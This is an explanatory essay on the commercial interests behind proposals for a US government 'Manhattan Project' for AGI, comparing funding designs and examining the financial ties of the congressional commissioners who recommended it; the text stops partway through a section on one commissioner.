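# Commercial interests behind calls for a Manhattan Project for AGI

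## What a Manhattan Project for AGI would be, and who has called for one

A Manhattan Project for AGI is a proposed crash programme in which the US government would lead or mainly pay for the development of artificial general intelligence. Its advocates mostly argue that China might otherwise build AGI first. Since June 2024, a former OpenAI researcher has forecast such a project and a commission that advises Congress has recommended one, while OpenAI and the Trump administration have used the name for plans of their own. Some of these people and firms would make money if the government took the advice, which is a reason to check the advice but doesn't make it bad.

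### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition. The one closest to the policy debate comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which describes AI that at least matches people in every kind of thinking and also outperforms the most brilliant of them at every task. A machine that matched an ordinary person at everything would meet the first part of this definition but not the second, which is close to what researchers usually call superintelligence. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, an early academic paper on crash programmes for AGI, Levin and Maas (2020) distinguish the two ideas but expect the gap between them to be short, since a machine with human-level understanding would still have a computer's speed and memory. To follow the policy argument, it is enough to define AGI by the lower bar, as an AI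 system that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive tasks.

The companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. Training takes compute, meaning chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity to run them. It produces a set of model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies the file of weights has the model without having paid for the compute, and much of the security case for state involvement rests on this. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. A good open-weight model competes with the labs that sell access to closed models, because it offers a similar product for free.

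### The wartime project

The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs. The US Army directed it from 1942 to 1946, mostly under General Leslie Groves, and at its peak it employed nearly 130,000 people. According to Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?*, the Army Corps of Engineers set up a "Manhattan Engineer District" to hide the bomb work. Groves had worried that the earlier name, Development of Substitute Materials, would draw attention. Industrial companies, including the engineering firm Stone & Webster and the chemical company DuPont, did much of the building under contracts that set what they earned. Brookings puts the cost through the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion in the dollars of the time. That is between $28 billion and $37 billion in 2025 dollars, depending on the price index. More than four-fifths of the money went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee and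 Hanford in Washington State, the sites that made the uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, where J. Robert Oppenheimer's laboratory designed the bombs, cost $74 million, about 4 per cent of the total.

Adjusting for prices understates how much of the economy the project took up. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), a study for the research group Epoch AI, instead uses the project's share of national output. At the peak that share was 0.4 per cent, which would be about $122 billion a year today. Levin and Maas used the same measure in 2020, and supposed that a programme on this scale would be out of reach for private companies.

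A Manhattan-sized budget no longer distinguishes a state programme from ordinary business. In July 2025, Berg and Ho projected that spending on AI hardware in the United States would average around $230 billion a year on existing trends, without a national project. In their view, a government could still contribute by putting the chips that companies now hold separately under one organisation and using emergency powers to get them electricity. They estimate that pooling the chips alone would bring the largest training runs forward by about a year. They calculate that a full project could run a training job by the end of 2027 with 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. They present this as an estimate of what is physically possible and make no recommendation.

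### The calls, in order

- 4 June 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay in which one chapter, *IV. The Project*, forecast a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.
- 13 November 2024: OpenAI (2024) published an infrastructure blueprint that placed the Manhattan Project in a list of great American building efforts and asked for government help with permits, transmission lines and the financing of energy projects.
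- 19 November 2024: The commission sent Congress its annual report, which all 12 members had approved, with a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI at the head of its recommendations.
- 28 February 2025: Energy Secretary Chris Wright, visiting Oak Ridge, declared the start of "Manhattan Project 2".
- 24 November 2025: President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to use AI in science, and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's.

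People in the Silicon Valley AI scene had discussed the idea for years before Aschenbrenner's essay brought it into the mainstream, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the government might set up and secure such an effort. Levin and Maas had already asked how to tell when a crash programme would work. They argued that more money speeds up a project only once the main theoretical problems are solved and the rest is engineering that many teams can do in parallel; a huge budget for nuclear weapons in 1932 would probably not have produced a bomb by 1935. In 2020 they thought AGI had most likely not reached that point, in part because no AI lab had yet secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding.

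Only the commission's entry is a plain request for a government AGI programme. Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive, saying that the project will happen whether or not anyone likes it. But he also advocates the project in the chapter, arguing at length that the country will need the government for security, safety and a sane chain of command, and concluding that the project is the only sane option. Kannegieter (2024) criticised the forecast on the legal site Lawfare, arguing that the essay's case for imminent AGI rests on assumptions that need much more scrutiny.

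Wright's remark was narrower than a proposal for the government to build AGI. The Nashville public radio station WPLN reported that he announced a push for nuclear energy at Oak Ridge, mainly to power AI. In a written statement the same day, the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025), he spoke of "a new Manhattan Project" and said that winning the AI race would first require "energy dominance". At the event, more than 1,000 government scientists tried out frontier models on their own research problems.

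Trump did not do so in the Genesis Mission order either. The text, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), never mentions AGI. It directs the Energy Secretary to set up a platform that joins supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI models, and to list at least 20 research challenges in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. But a federal website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, now presents the Genesis Mission as the flagship science effort in a national race for "Super Intelligence". In October 2026, Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, reported that the force has no statutory authority. It therefore falls short of the programme that the commission wanted Congress to establish and fund. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds that comparisons of AI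 to nuclear weapons are ubiquitous in government rhetoric and policy debate, and thinks they are misdirecting policy.

### Three different projects under one name

Sometimes the phrase means a state-run project. Most of Aschenbrenner's chapter describes this version, in which the leading labs merge more or less voluntarily, a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure location, and the government sits at the top of the chain of command. He argues that a startup can't protect its weights against a determined Chinese intelligence service, and that no chief executive should personally command what may be the most powerful military technology in existence. Companies would go back to selling civilian applications once the dangerous period had passed.

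The term can also mean a project that the state pays companies to run. Aschenbrenner allows for this too, suggesting that it might resemble the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who brought the idea to his colleagues, was more definite, telling Axios (2025) that the project "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the executive branch should work out the details. He added that the original Manhattan Project also consisted of contracts with industry.

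He is right that companies did the work, but the comparison leaves out the government's control over it. The Army imposed the secrecy and ran atomic weapons research and production until a civilian agency took over in January 1947, and no contractor owned a bomb it could sell after the war. The commission recommended multiyear contracting authority (permission for agencies to commit to purchases over several years) and funding for "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies", but did not specify who would own the resulting AGI.

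The loosest use of the term covers government help for companies building AI. OpenAI's blueprint is the clearest case. It proposed economic zones where data centres and power plants would get faster permits, a transmission act on the scale of the 1956 interstate highway law, and government "backstops", such as commitments to buy energy, that would lower the risk for private investors in power projects. It included no state laboratory, and the companies would still own the models and decide what to train. Wright's promise of nuclear power for AI also fits this use. The Genesis Mission fits none of the three uses very well, because the state runs the platform but the purpose is scientific research.

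An argument for one of these projects need not support another. If the government alone could keep AGI weights out of Chinese hands, that would be a reason for guarded buildings and vetted staff, but not by itself a reason for cheaper electricity at a private data centre whose security stayed the same.

### Commercial interest, and how to check for it

A commercial interest is a financial gain that a person or firm could expect if the policy they advocate were adopted, whatever their motive for advocating it. For example, a researcher who founds an AI company because she believes AGI is close, and then says so in public, has an interest in the claim and also believes it. In this debate, the gain can take three main forms.

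Contracts, in which an agency buys models, cloud services or data-centre capacity, are the most visible benefit to companies. Compute subsidies lower a company's costs without the government buying anything from it. They can take the form of cheap land, tax relief, or a promise to cover lenders' losses, which reduces the interest on a loan. Protection from competitors is harder to see, because no public money needs to change hands. A ban on Chinese models would protect American labs, and a national consortium with few members would protect those members. Priority over other buyers, which the wartime project had and used, can have a similar effect. The commission asked for the highest US defence rating, DX, for items in the AI supply chain. Suppliers must fill DX orders before others, so if only the project's members could place such orders for chips, everyone else would wait longer for theirs.

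Five questions can then be put to any advocate:

1. What exactly does the advocate ask for? The request may be much smaller than the historical comparison around it, as it was at Oak Ridge.
2. Who would receive the money, or the protection?
3. Did the financial tie exist when the advocate gave the advice? Someone who publishes a forecast and invests in it afterwards may simply be acting on a belief, though from that day on he gains whenever others come to share it.
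4. Did the advocate disclose the tie, and did the audience have a fair chance of noticing?
5. Do people without the tie say the same? If they do, the argument doesn't depend on the interested party's word. If they don't, it may still be true, since companies know things about their own technology that outsiders can't see, but it needs evidence that someone else can check.

The same questions apply to opponents. A lab that expected to be left out of a national consortium would have a financial interest in its failure, and so might a company whose business depends on open-weight models that officials running a secretive state project would want to restrict.

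Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* includes a photograph of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, standing beside Wright at the news conference. OpenAI had co-hosted the day's event with nine national laboratories, as the department disclosed in its press release. Wright asked for energy, and OpenAI had an interest in that request because abundant power is worth a great deal to any firm that runs large data centres. That interest has no bearing on whether the country needs the power, which is a question for people who study electricity demand and don't run data centres.

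## How the design of the project decides which companies gain

OpenAI would welcome cheap electricity under almost any plan for AGI, but its support for the rest of the plan would depend mostly on who ends up owning the models. Proposals named after the Manhattan Project come in four designs: a government-owned project with hired contractors, government contracts under which the company keeps the model, tax credits and cheap land and power for private building, and loan guarantees. A frontier lab could make a fortune under one design and lose its main business under another, so whether a company has an interest in "a Manhattan Project" depends on the design.

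To compare them, suppose a frontier lab plans to build a $50 billion computing cluster and train a new model on it. The lab is invented, and the percentages are round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Design | Who pays | Who owns the weights | Who bears the loss if the model fails | Gain to the invented lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-owned project | Government | Government | Government | $2.5 billion, from a 5% fixed fee |
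| Full public funding, private model | Government | Lab | Government | $50 billion saved |
| Tax credit | Lab and its investors, less 35% | Lab | Investors lose $32.5 billion, the Treasury $17.5 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Loan guarantee | Lab, with $50 billion of borrowed money | Lab | Shareholders first, then the government | $1 billion a year, if interest falls by two percentage points |

The last column doesn't settle which design is best for the lab, because every figure in it leaves out something large.

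### A government-owned project with hired contractors

Here the government buys the cluster, owns everything in it including the weights, and hires companies to build and run it. The lab earns a fixed fee agreed before the work starts. If the cluster ended up costing $70 billion, the lab would still get its $2.5 billion and the government would pay the overrun. This arrangement is familiar in American science. Lockwood (2024) points out in *A critique of the call for public AI* that the contractor UT-Battelle runs Oak Ridge, and that companies such as IBM and HPE have decades of experience building computers for the national laboratories.

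A lab that works for a fee gives up the earnings from the model. Let V be what the lab expects the model to earn over its lifetime, in billions of today's dollars and after running costs. If the lab builds the cluster with its own money, it makes V − 50. If it works as a contractor, it makes 2.5. Contracting is the better deal only when V is below 52.5, or when the lab expects a profit of less than 5% on its investment. Managers who think they are about to build AGI expect far more than that. Managers who privately doubt it might find the fee attractive, so outsiders could learn something about a lab's forecasts from its willingness to work for a fee.

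The same project would affect other companies differently. Chipmakers and gas turbine suppliers would sell the same products whoever owned the data centres. Cloud companies could earn fees for running the data centres, but they would lose rental income if the state stopped renting their capacity. Defence software firms, which fit AI models to military networks, might do better than expected, because agencies would still need them and firms without their own model would no longer have to pay a lab's margin. Smaller AI companies would suffer if the project could get priority for chips.

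### DuPont's one-dollar contract

The best-known precedent is the contract under which DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford. The company asked for its costs plus one dollar and gave its patents to the government. According to General Groves's memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (quoted in Isegoria, 2025), DuPont's president wanted no profit of any kind and wanted to be certain that the company would receive no patent rights. The contract included the dollar "for purely legal reasons". The government paid it in full soon after Japan's defeat, but its auditors then asked for 33 cents back because the contract had not yet run its full term.

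The Manhattan District's official history of the project's patents (1946) confirms the part about patents, but only for Hanford. DuPont's other contracts with the project had the standard patent clauses.

DuPont insisted on such terms for two reasons. The first was its reputation. According to the Nuclear Museum, DuPont feared being called a war profiteer, as it had been after producing gunpowder in the First World War. The second was the risk, which the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford* describes. By September 1943 all the plutonium in existence weighed about four millionths of a pound, and DuPont had to build a plant that would make about a pound a day. The plan at that point gave each reactor about 1,500 tubes, and the failure of as few as 15 in the worst places might have stopped it working. DuPont had told the government twice that it had no experience in the field, and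 signed in December 1942 only because the government insisted.

DuPont therefore bargained hard to limit its losses but made little effort to secure gains. The government accepted responsibility for every hazard, since no group of insurers could have covered them, and set up a fund under DuPont's control to settle smaller claims for years afterwards. In return, the company gave up things it didn't much want. It had no plans to sell plutonium, and according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, it vowed to leave the bomb business after the war. In the invented example, this means V was close to zero for DuPont. A frontier lab that signed the same contract would be handing over its main product, so DuPont's restraint is poor evidence of how an AI company would behave.

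DuPont gained slightly more from the Manhattan Project than its one-dollar fee. *Making the Invisible Engineer Visible* (Johnston, 2011) describes how its engineers learned reactor design alongside the Chicago physicists and how the company built up a nuclear workforce that ranged from designers to reactor operators. DuPont later ran the reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina from 1950 to 1989. It took that job reluctantly and on the same terms, as Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported in 1950, so the job doesn't seem to have been a delayed reward. An AI contractor would probably gain more from what its staff learned, because better ways of training a secret model would also work for commercial ones. The gain would depend heavily on whether the secrecy rules let staff use what they knew.

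Other wartime contractors kept more rights to their inventions. General Electric asked to keep title to any invention that wasn't important to the project, and some of its production contracts gave it that right. When established manufacturers adapted their own products for the project, the government controlled the atomic uses of any resulting invention, but the standard clause left the manufacturer at least the sole licence to use it in other fields.

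Aschenbrenner imagines something similar for AGI, with the labs returning to civilian products after the dangerous period. But the uses of a general-purpose model are much harder to separate than those of a pump. The same weights can draft an insurance letter and find a security flaw in a power station's software, so a state that wanted exclusive control of the second ability would have to restrict the first too.

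### Contracts under which the company keeps the model

The government could instead pay for the cluster and let the lab own what comes out of it. This too has a wartime precedent, in the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran the early atomic research. Its contracts often used the long-form patent clause, which let contractors keep the title to their inventions and let the government use them freely for defence. A more recent model is Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 programme in which the government paid for much of the development of COVID-19 vaccines and ordered doses in advance, while the manufacturers kept ownership of their products. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* proposes this model for AI, on the grounds that a literal Manhattan Project isn't feasible.

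This is by far the best design for the invented lab, which ends up with V instead of V − 50. But the $50 billion saving assumes that the lab would have built the cluster anyway. Economists call the part of an outcome that public money causes "additionality", and here the lab gains more when additionality is lower. A lab that would have built the cluster without help gains the full $50 billion and the country gets no extra compute, whereas a lab that had held back because it expected the model to earn only $40 billion gains $40 billion and the country gets a cluster that wouldn't otherwise exist.

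The figure also leaves out whatever the government asks for in return, such as security clearances for staff, guarded buildings or priority access to the compute, which could be expensive. If the programme is meant to keep the weights away from China, these are also the main thing the public would be buying.

Full funding is an extreme case, and a long purchase agreement is more likely. Suppose the government promised to buy $5 billion of AI services a year for ten years, as the commission's multiyear contracting authority would permit. The total is again $50 billion, but the lab has to pay to run the services, so it gains only its profit margin, which at 30% would be $15 billion. The lab could also borrow more easily, because its customer can't go bankrupt. If the government paid only on delivery, the lab would bear the loss when a model failed.

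Frontier labs gain most from this design, followed by the cloud companies that host classified work and the defence software firms that connect the models to it. Rivals without a contract lose. A small lab that has to raise money from investors would be competing against one with publicly funded compute, and the security requirements would make it hard for the small lab to join the project later. For a large lab, this protection from competition might be worth as much as the funding.

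### Tax credits, land and power

With a tax credit, the company builds for itself and the government gives up part of the tax the company owes. OpenAI has asked for this kind of help. A 35% credit on a hypothetical $50 billion cluster would be worth $17.5 billion. The company would keep the model weights and would not have to give the government a licence or a discount, or improve its security, in return.

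It is less clear whether the lab would get the money. A loss-making lab has no tax to set the credit against, so it gets nothing for the time being unless the law lets it take cash or sell the credit. The credit also goes to whoever owns the equipment. If a lab rents from a cloud company, the cloud company claims the credit and the lab benefits only if the rent falls. Part of the money may also go to chipmakers. If chip factories are already at full capacity, subsidised buyers bid against each other for the same chips, and the chipmaker can raise its prices.

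Faster permits and grid connections can be worth more to a lab than a generous electricity discount. If the cluster drew one gigawatt around the clock, it would use 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and each cent off the price per kilowatt-hour would save about $88 million. If a finished $50 billion cluster stood idle for a year waiting for power, it would cost its owner $3 billion in interest alone, at a rate of 6%. Power suppliers gain from the extra demand either way, and other customers may pay more if supply doesn't keep up.

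A credit open to every company pays in proportion to spending, so the biggest spenders get the most. A rival with a $500 million cluster would get $175 million. It would still be better off than under a programme that fully funded one or two other labs.

### Loan guarantees

A loan guarantee, or backstop, costs the government nothing upfront and lowers the borrower's interest rate. A cut of two percentage points on $50 billion of debt would save the borrower $1 billion a year. Over ten years, discounted at 5%, that saving is worth about $7.7 billion today, less than half the value of the tax credit. OpenAI still got into a public dispute over a backstop, and the interest saving doesn't explain why anyone would object so strongly.

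It leaves out the chance of failure. Suppose the model has an even chance of earning $80 billion or $10 billion. On average it earns $45 billion, so the $50 billion cluster is a bad investment and sensible lenders would refuse. Now suppose the government guarantees the whole debt, and ignore interest. Half the time, the lab repays its lenders and keeps $30 billion. The other half, it hands over the $10 billion, its shareholders get nothing, and the public pays the missing $40 billion. On average the lab gains $15 billion and the public loses $20 billion, so the guarantee makes a project that destroys value on average attractive to the people who decide whether to build it.

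A loan guarantee covers the lenders' losses while the borrower keeps the gains. DuPont also wanted the government to cover its losses, but it gave up the gains. Governments can correct the imbalance in a guarantee by charging a proper fee or taking a share of the profits, and a request that offers either should be viewed more favorably than one that doesn't.

Loan guarantees help young labs and the specialist data-centre firms that build for them most, because these companies have to pay high interest rates. Google and Microsoft can already borrow cheaply, so a guarantee would reduce one of their advantages over OpenAI and Anthropic. Large and small AI companies may well disagree about guarantees for this reason.

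### Why a literal Manhattan Project could hurt the labs

Labs would have good commercial reasons to fear an actual Manhattan Project, including the loss of their model weights. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, but it would pay roughly the market price at the time, which owners who expected AGI within a few years would consider far too low. Even so, the government would have to pay a very large sum. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on how the US government is likely to control AI, calls a new Manhattan Project unrealistic partly because the industry already has more than $1 trillion in private funding.

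A contract that lets a lab keep its model protects the lab's ownership less than it seems to, because the government may later change the terms. In the summer of 1942, President Roosevelt ordered that patents be used to give the government as much control as possible over the atomic project. Some companies and universities had already signed contracts with a long-form clause that let them keep their inventions. Government lawyers renegotiated these contracts to use a short form, which let a government officer decide who would own the inventions. According to the Manhattan District's records, the change was retroactive to the start of each contract. A lab that takes public money today on the understanding that it keeps its model could face a similar change if the model turned out to be AGI.

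Secrecy would also be expensive. *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Gross, 2019) studies about 11,200 US patent applications that the government put under secrecy orders in the Second World War. The orders stopped examination of the application and forbade the inventor to disclose the invention or file for a patent abroad. Gross notes in a later version of the study that the patent office can still issue such orders. An AI lab makes its money by letting millions of people use its model, so an equivalent order on a model would end that business.

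Even without secrecy, the government might decide who could buy the labs' AI. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, expects that the US government may want to restrict sales of the best AI to other countries and perhaps to its own citizens. He compares the labs to Lockheed Martin or Boeing, private companies that sell mostly to the government under rules the government writes. The government can also end the relationship, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

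AGI companies face expropriation risk, the chance that a government takes a company's property or most of its value, whether by seizure, a special tax or a forced sale. Bostrom thinks they may be more exposed to it than arms manufacturers, which protect themselves by lobbying and spreading their factories across politically important districts. An AGI company might make enormous profits while employing few people and being blamed for mass unemployment.

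Senator Sanders has already proposed a 50% public stake in AI companies, which OpenAI's chief executive said he couldn't support, though he favoured some public equity (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public ownership in AI*). A small stake might even be useful to a lab. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and poor profits.

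### Bostrom's private alternative

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes keeping AGI in private hands. In his "open global investment" model, one or more companies develop AGI, people and governments worldwide can buy shares, and the host government sets the safety rules. The companies would have stronger internal governance than ordinary firms, and states could add international agreements. Lowering the risk of expropriation is one of the model's defining features.

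He proposes that the government promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the company or impose confiscatory taxes on it. The company could also hold some intellectual property through overseas subsidiaries and put data centres in several countries. As the most extreme measure, a group of foreign governments could hold cryptographic keys, and the American data centres would shut down if too many of those governments stopped sending approval. The simplest protection is for enough influential people to own shares, since they will oppose any attempt to confiscate them.

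The government would give up only the option of taking the company or its profits. It could still block a dangerous product, halt development until the company met safety standards, or insist on vetting technical staff.

Among the plan's advantages over a Manhattan Project, Bostrom lists that it "may be more agreeable to many incumbents", including the managers, staff and investors of today's AI companies, and that it needs no massive public funding. He leaves open whether there should be one company or several. If there were one, the government could subsidise it, restrict its rivals' access to chips and let it buy those rivals without antitrust trouble. That would be worth more to the chosen company than anything in the table above.

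His argument from fairness is weaker than it first appears. A project that belonged only to Americans would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. He estimates that its ownership would have a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, of about 0.96, compared with perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. His model is therefore slightly more equal globally, but much less equal within the United States. By his own figures, the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of listed shares, while his calculation for the national project assumes that every American has the same stake.

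Storing weights in a foreign data centre makes them harder for Washington to seize, but may well make them easier for a foreign intelligence service to steal. Bostrom would spread the data centres only as far as security allows, which may not be far if the advocates of a Manhattan Project are right about Chinese espionage.

He writes that an AGI company might avoid a shutdown by "strategically invoking the specter of Chinese competition". The argument for a state project is therefore also useful to a company that wants the state to leave it alone. China may be a serious competitor, but a lab's warnings about China don't show whether the lab wants a state project or wants to be left alone.

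### What an interested company should ask for

If the model is worth V, the invented lab ends up with V under full public funding, V − 32.5 with the tax credit, roughly V − 42 with the guarantee if the model succeeds, and 2.5 as a contractor. If commercial interest drove the advice, a lab that expects its model to be very valuable would ask the government to provide money or bear the risk while the lab keeps the weights. It might like the comparison to the Manhattan Project because the name conveys urgency and scale, but it would stay quiet about government ownership or object to it.

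Chipmakers, power companies and their shareholders should support anything that leads to more building. They have less reason to like the plan that Berg and Ho studied, which would begin by pooling chips that companies have already bought. Cloud companies should want tax credits and hosting contracts. Defence software firms should favour large government programmes and care less than the labs about who owns the model. Small labs and developers of open-weight models should oppose any programme with only a few members, but tolerate credits that anyone can claim.

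A lab that asked the government to take ownership of its model weights would be acting against its commercial interest, and its advice should be taken more seriously as a result. Requests that serve a lab's interest may still be sincere, because people who believe that private companies will build AGI faster and more safely than the state would make the same requests.

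## The congressional commission's recommendation and its members' outside work

Members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission have careers outside it, although the commission itself has no product to sell and so looks like a more neutral advocate of an AGI project than a frontier lab does. Jacob Helberg and Michael Kuiken were the two commissioners who spoke most prominently for the project. Helberg was advising the chief executive of a defence contractor at the time, and Kuiken joined an advisory council at Anthropic nine months later. Whether these ties should count against the recommendation depends largely on their dates and on whether the commission had good evidence that didn't rely on anyone's word.

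### A body that can only advise

Congress created the commission, known as the USCC, in October 2000. It studies how trade with China affects American security and sends Congress a report with recommendations every year. The leaders of both parties in the House and Senate choose the members. Of those serving in 2024, for example, the Republican Kevin McCarthy had picked Helberg, and the Democrat Chuck Schumer had picked Kuiken. The commission can't fund an AI programme or sign a contract with a company. Congress would have to give an agency the money and legal authority to do so.

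The 2024 report drew on six public hearings with 59 expert witnesses, and on briefings that were partly classified. The commissioners singled out ten of its 32 recommendations as the most important. The AGI programme was the first of the ten, ahead of proposals to end duty-free treatment for cheap parcels and to remove tax breaks for investors in blacklisted Chinese companies.

The unanimous vote for the report is weaker support for the AGI programme than it sounds, because the members voted on the whole document. A commissioner with doubts about one item would have had to object openly or reject the other 31 as well. Still, Helberg and Kuiken had only two of the 12 votes. The USCC biographies of Reva Price, Cliff Sims and Jonathan Stivers, who also voted for the report, describe careers in government and policy organisations and mention no AI company.

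Outside jobs are normal for commissioners. A 2005 amendment to the commission's founding law deals with how the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which governs outside advice to the government, applies to the commission. That act mainly covers open meetings and a balance of viewpoints, and it doesn't stop people from advising on the industry they work in. The commission's published biographies of its members list jobs and board seats but not shareholdings.

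### What the recommendation would pay for

The commission's main clause recommends that Congress "establish and fund" a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. "Acquiring" is a slightly odd verb here, since the original Manhattan Project built the bomb. A government can acquire something by building it or by buying it from a company, and the two actions listed below the main clause fit buying better.

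The first action is to give the executive branch multiyear contracting authority, which agencies need because Congress usually funds them one year at a time. The funding would go to "leading" AI, cloud and data-centre companies "and others". In late 2024 the leading AI companies would presumably have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the leading cloud companies were Amazon, Microsoft and Google. "Others" could cover almost any company, from chipmakers to defence software firms.

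Second, the commission wanted Congress to direct the Secretary of Defense to give a DX rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, DX orders take priority over DO orders, which take priority over ordinary commercial orders. The buyer still pays for the goods, but early delivery can be worth more than a discount during a shortage.

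The commission didn't define the ecosystem, which might include chips, memory, electrical transformers, cooling equipment and perhaps gas turbines. If all of these had the top rating no matter who ordered them, the rating would no longer give one AI company an advantage over another. It would instead disadvantage everyone else who needed the same parts, including weapons programmes with a lower rating. The wording could also mean that only orders from the project's contractors would get the rating.

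The commission named no company, budget or deadline. Tong reported for Reuters, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, that the commission stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategy. Neither of the two actions requires companies to guard their weights or vet their staff. The commission introduced them as "among" the steps it wanted, so it may have expected Congress to add conditions. As written, though, the recommendation comes closest to the design in which the government pays and the company keeps the model, which is the best design for a frontier lab.

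The commission left open who would own the AGI project, its top recommendation in 2024, but it was more definite about a military drone factory it recommended in November 2025. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2025 Recommendations* (2025) describes the factory as government-owned and contractor-operated, the same arrangement as at Hanford.

### Whose idea it was

The idea came from Kuiken, by his own account. In February 2025, three months after the report, he told Axios what he had argued to his fellow commissioners "when I put this idea on the table". He may have overstated his role, but Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair at the time, took part in the same interview and did not correct him in the published excerpt.

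The likely recipients are clearer from Kuiken's interview remark about contracts with AI companies than from the recommendation. When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, he said he would rather the US government had the capability than China's, and that the country would have to confront the risks along the way.

Press coverage had centred on Helberg instead. He was the commissioner Tong quoted in the Reuters story on the day of the report, saying that "China is racing towards AGI". Readers could easily have thought the proposal was his and explained it by his job at Palantir. Kuiken's account makes the Palantir tie a poor explanation of where the proposal came from, though it doesn't clear Helberg of a conflict, since he voted for the proposal and promoted it.

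Helberg's own example of what a partnership might do was something modest that companies could get without a Manhattan Project. He told Reuters that energy was a serious bottleneck for training large models, and suggested faster permits for data centres.

### Helberg's ties in November 2024

Helberg held his role at Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies, intelligence agencies and companies, when he gave the advice. *There's a 'tech war' brewing between the U.S. and China* (Daniel, 2023) identified him as a senior policy adviser to the company in September 2023, 14 months before the report. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a very critical profile of him by the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, dates his work for Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, to 2023–2025.

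Palantir, a defence software firm that doesn't train frontier models, could expect to gain from the recommendation, though less directly than OpenAI. Eight months before the report, The Intercept's *Tech Official Pushing TikTok Ban Could Reap Windfall From U.S.–China Cold War* (2024) raised a broader version of this concern. William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, called Helberg's two roles a clear conflict of interest, because the usual proposal for beating China is to subsidise the technology sector. The experts The Intercept consulted saw no apparent legal conflict that would exclude him from the commission.

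Scott Amey, a lawyer at the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, told The Intercept that Helberg should make clear whether he was speaking for Palantir's chief executive or for the commission. Helberg's record on this was mixed. His USCC biography opens with the Palantir job, but nobody mentioned the company at a commission hearing in February 2024 where he attacked TikTok. The Reuters story in November gave both of his positions in the same sentence.

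He was also bringing the industry and Congress together. According to NYU's *A.I. Leaders Press Advantage With Congress as China Tensions Rise* (2024), a notice about a former student, he organised a conference and private dinner in Washington on 1 May 2024 to build support for a harder line on China's progress in AI. More than 100 technology executives and investors were invited, including Karp. Even if he is unpaid, a commissioner who spends that much time with executives will hear their case for public money more often than anyone else's.

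There is also evidence that Helberg believed what he said. He published a book on technology and the global struggle for power in October 2021, before he joined either the commission or Palantir. Palantir may well have hired him because of his views on China. In that case the job would not explain his opinions well, but he would still have gained from a policy that helped his employer.

Helberg's investments could matter more than his job at Palantir. His stake in OpenAI is a more direct interest, because OpenAI is the sort of "leading" AI company that the recommendation would fund. In May 2025, as the nominee for under secretary of state for economic affairs, he filed an ethics disclosure. Bloomberg's *Ex-Palantir Adviser to Keep SpaceX, OpenAI Stakes in Trump Role* (2025) reported that he planned to keep his stakes in OpenAI, SpaceX and the weapons maker Anduril. Shaw (2025), in *Tech Insider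 Helberg Poised to Shape U.S. Foreign Policy*, counted hundreds of holdings, many of them connected to Founders Fund and Khosla Ventures, venture capital firms where Helberg's husband, Keith Rabois, has worked.

But the filing shows what he owned in May 2025, six months after the report. The Milken Institute's speaker biography, *Jacob Helberg*, calls him an early investor in several fast-growing technology companies, so some of the stakes could plausibly be older. If he already owned part of OpenAI in November 2024, his official biography didn't mention a financial interest he had in the commission's first recommendation. He may instead have bought the stake after the report, in line with his views.

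Jacob Helberg's term on the commission expired at the end of 2024, and he took office at the State Department on 16 October 2025, according to the Wikipedia article *Jacob Helberg*. He may have hoped for a job in the new administration when he spoke to Reuters two weeks after the election, but that would be a political ambition, not a commercial interest.

### Kuiken's ties, before and after

Kuiken's case is harder to judge because most of his known ties are more recent. He spent nearly 23 years in the Senate, first on the staff of the Armed Services Committee and then as Schumer's national security adviser. Axios' *Schumer loses longtime national security adviser* (2024) reported in May that he had just left for the private sector. Schumer had already put him on the commission.

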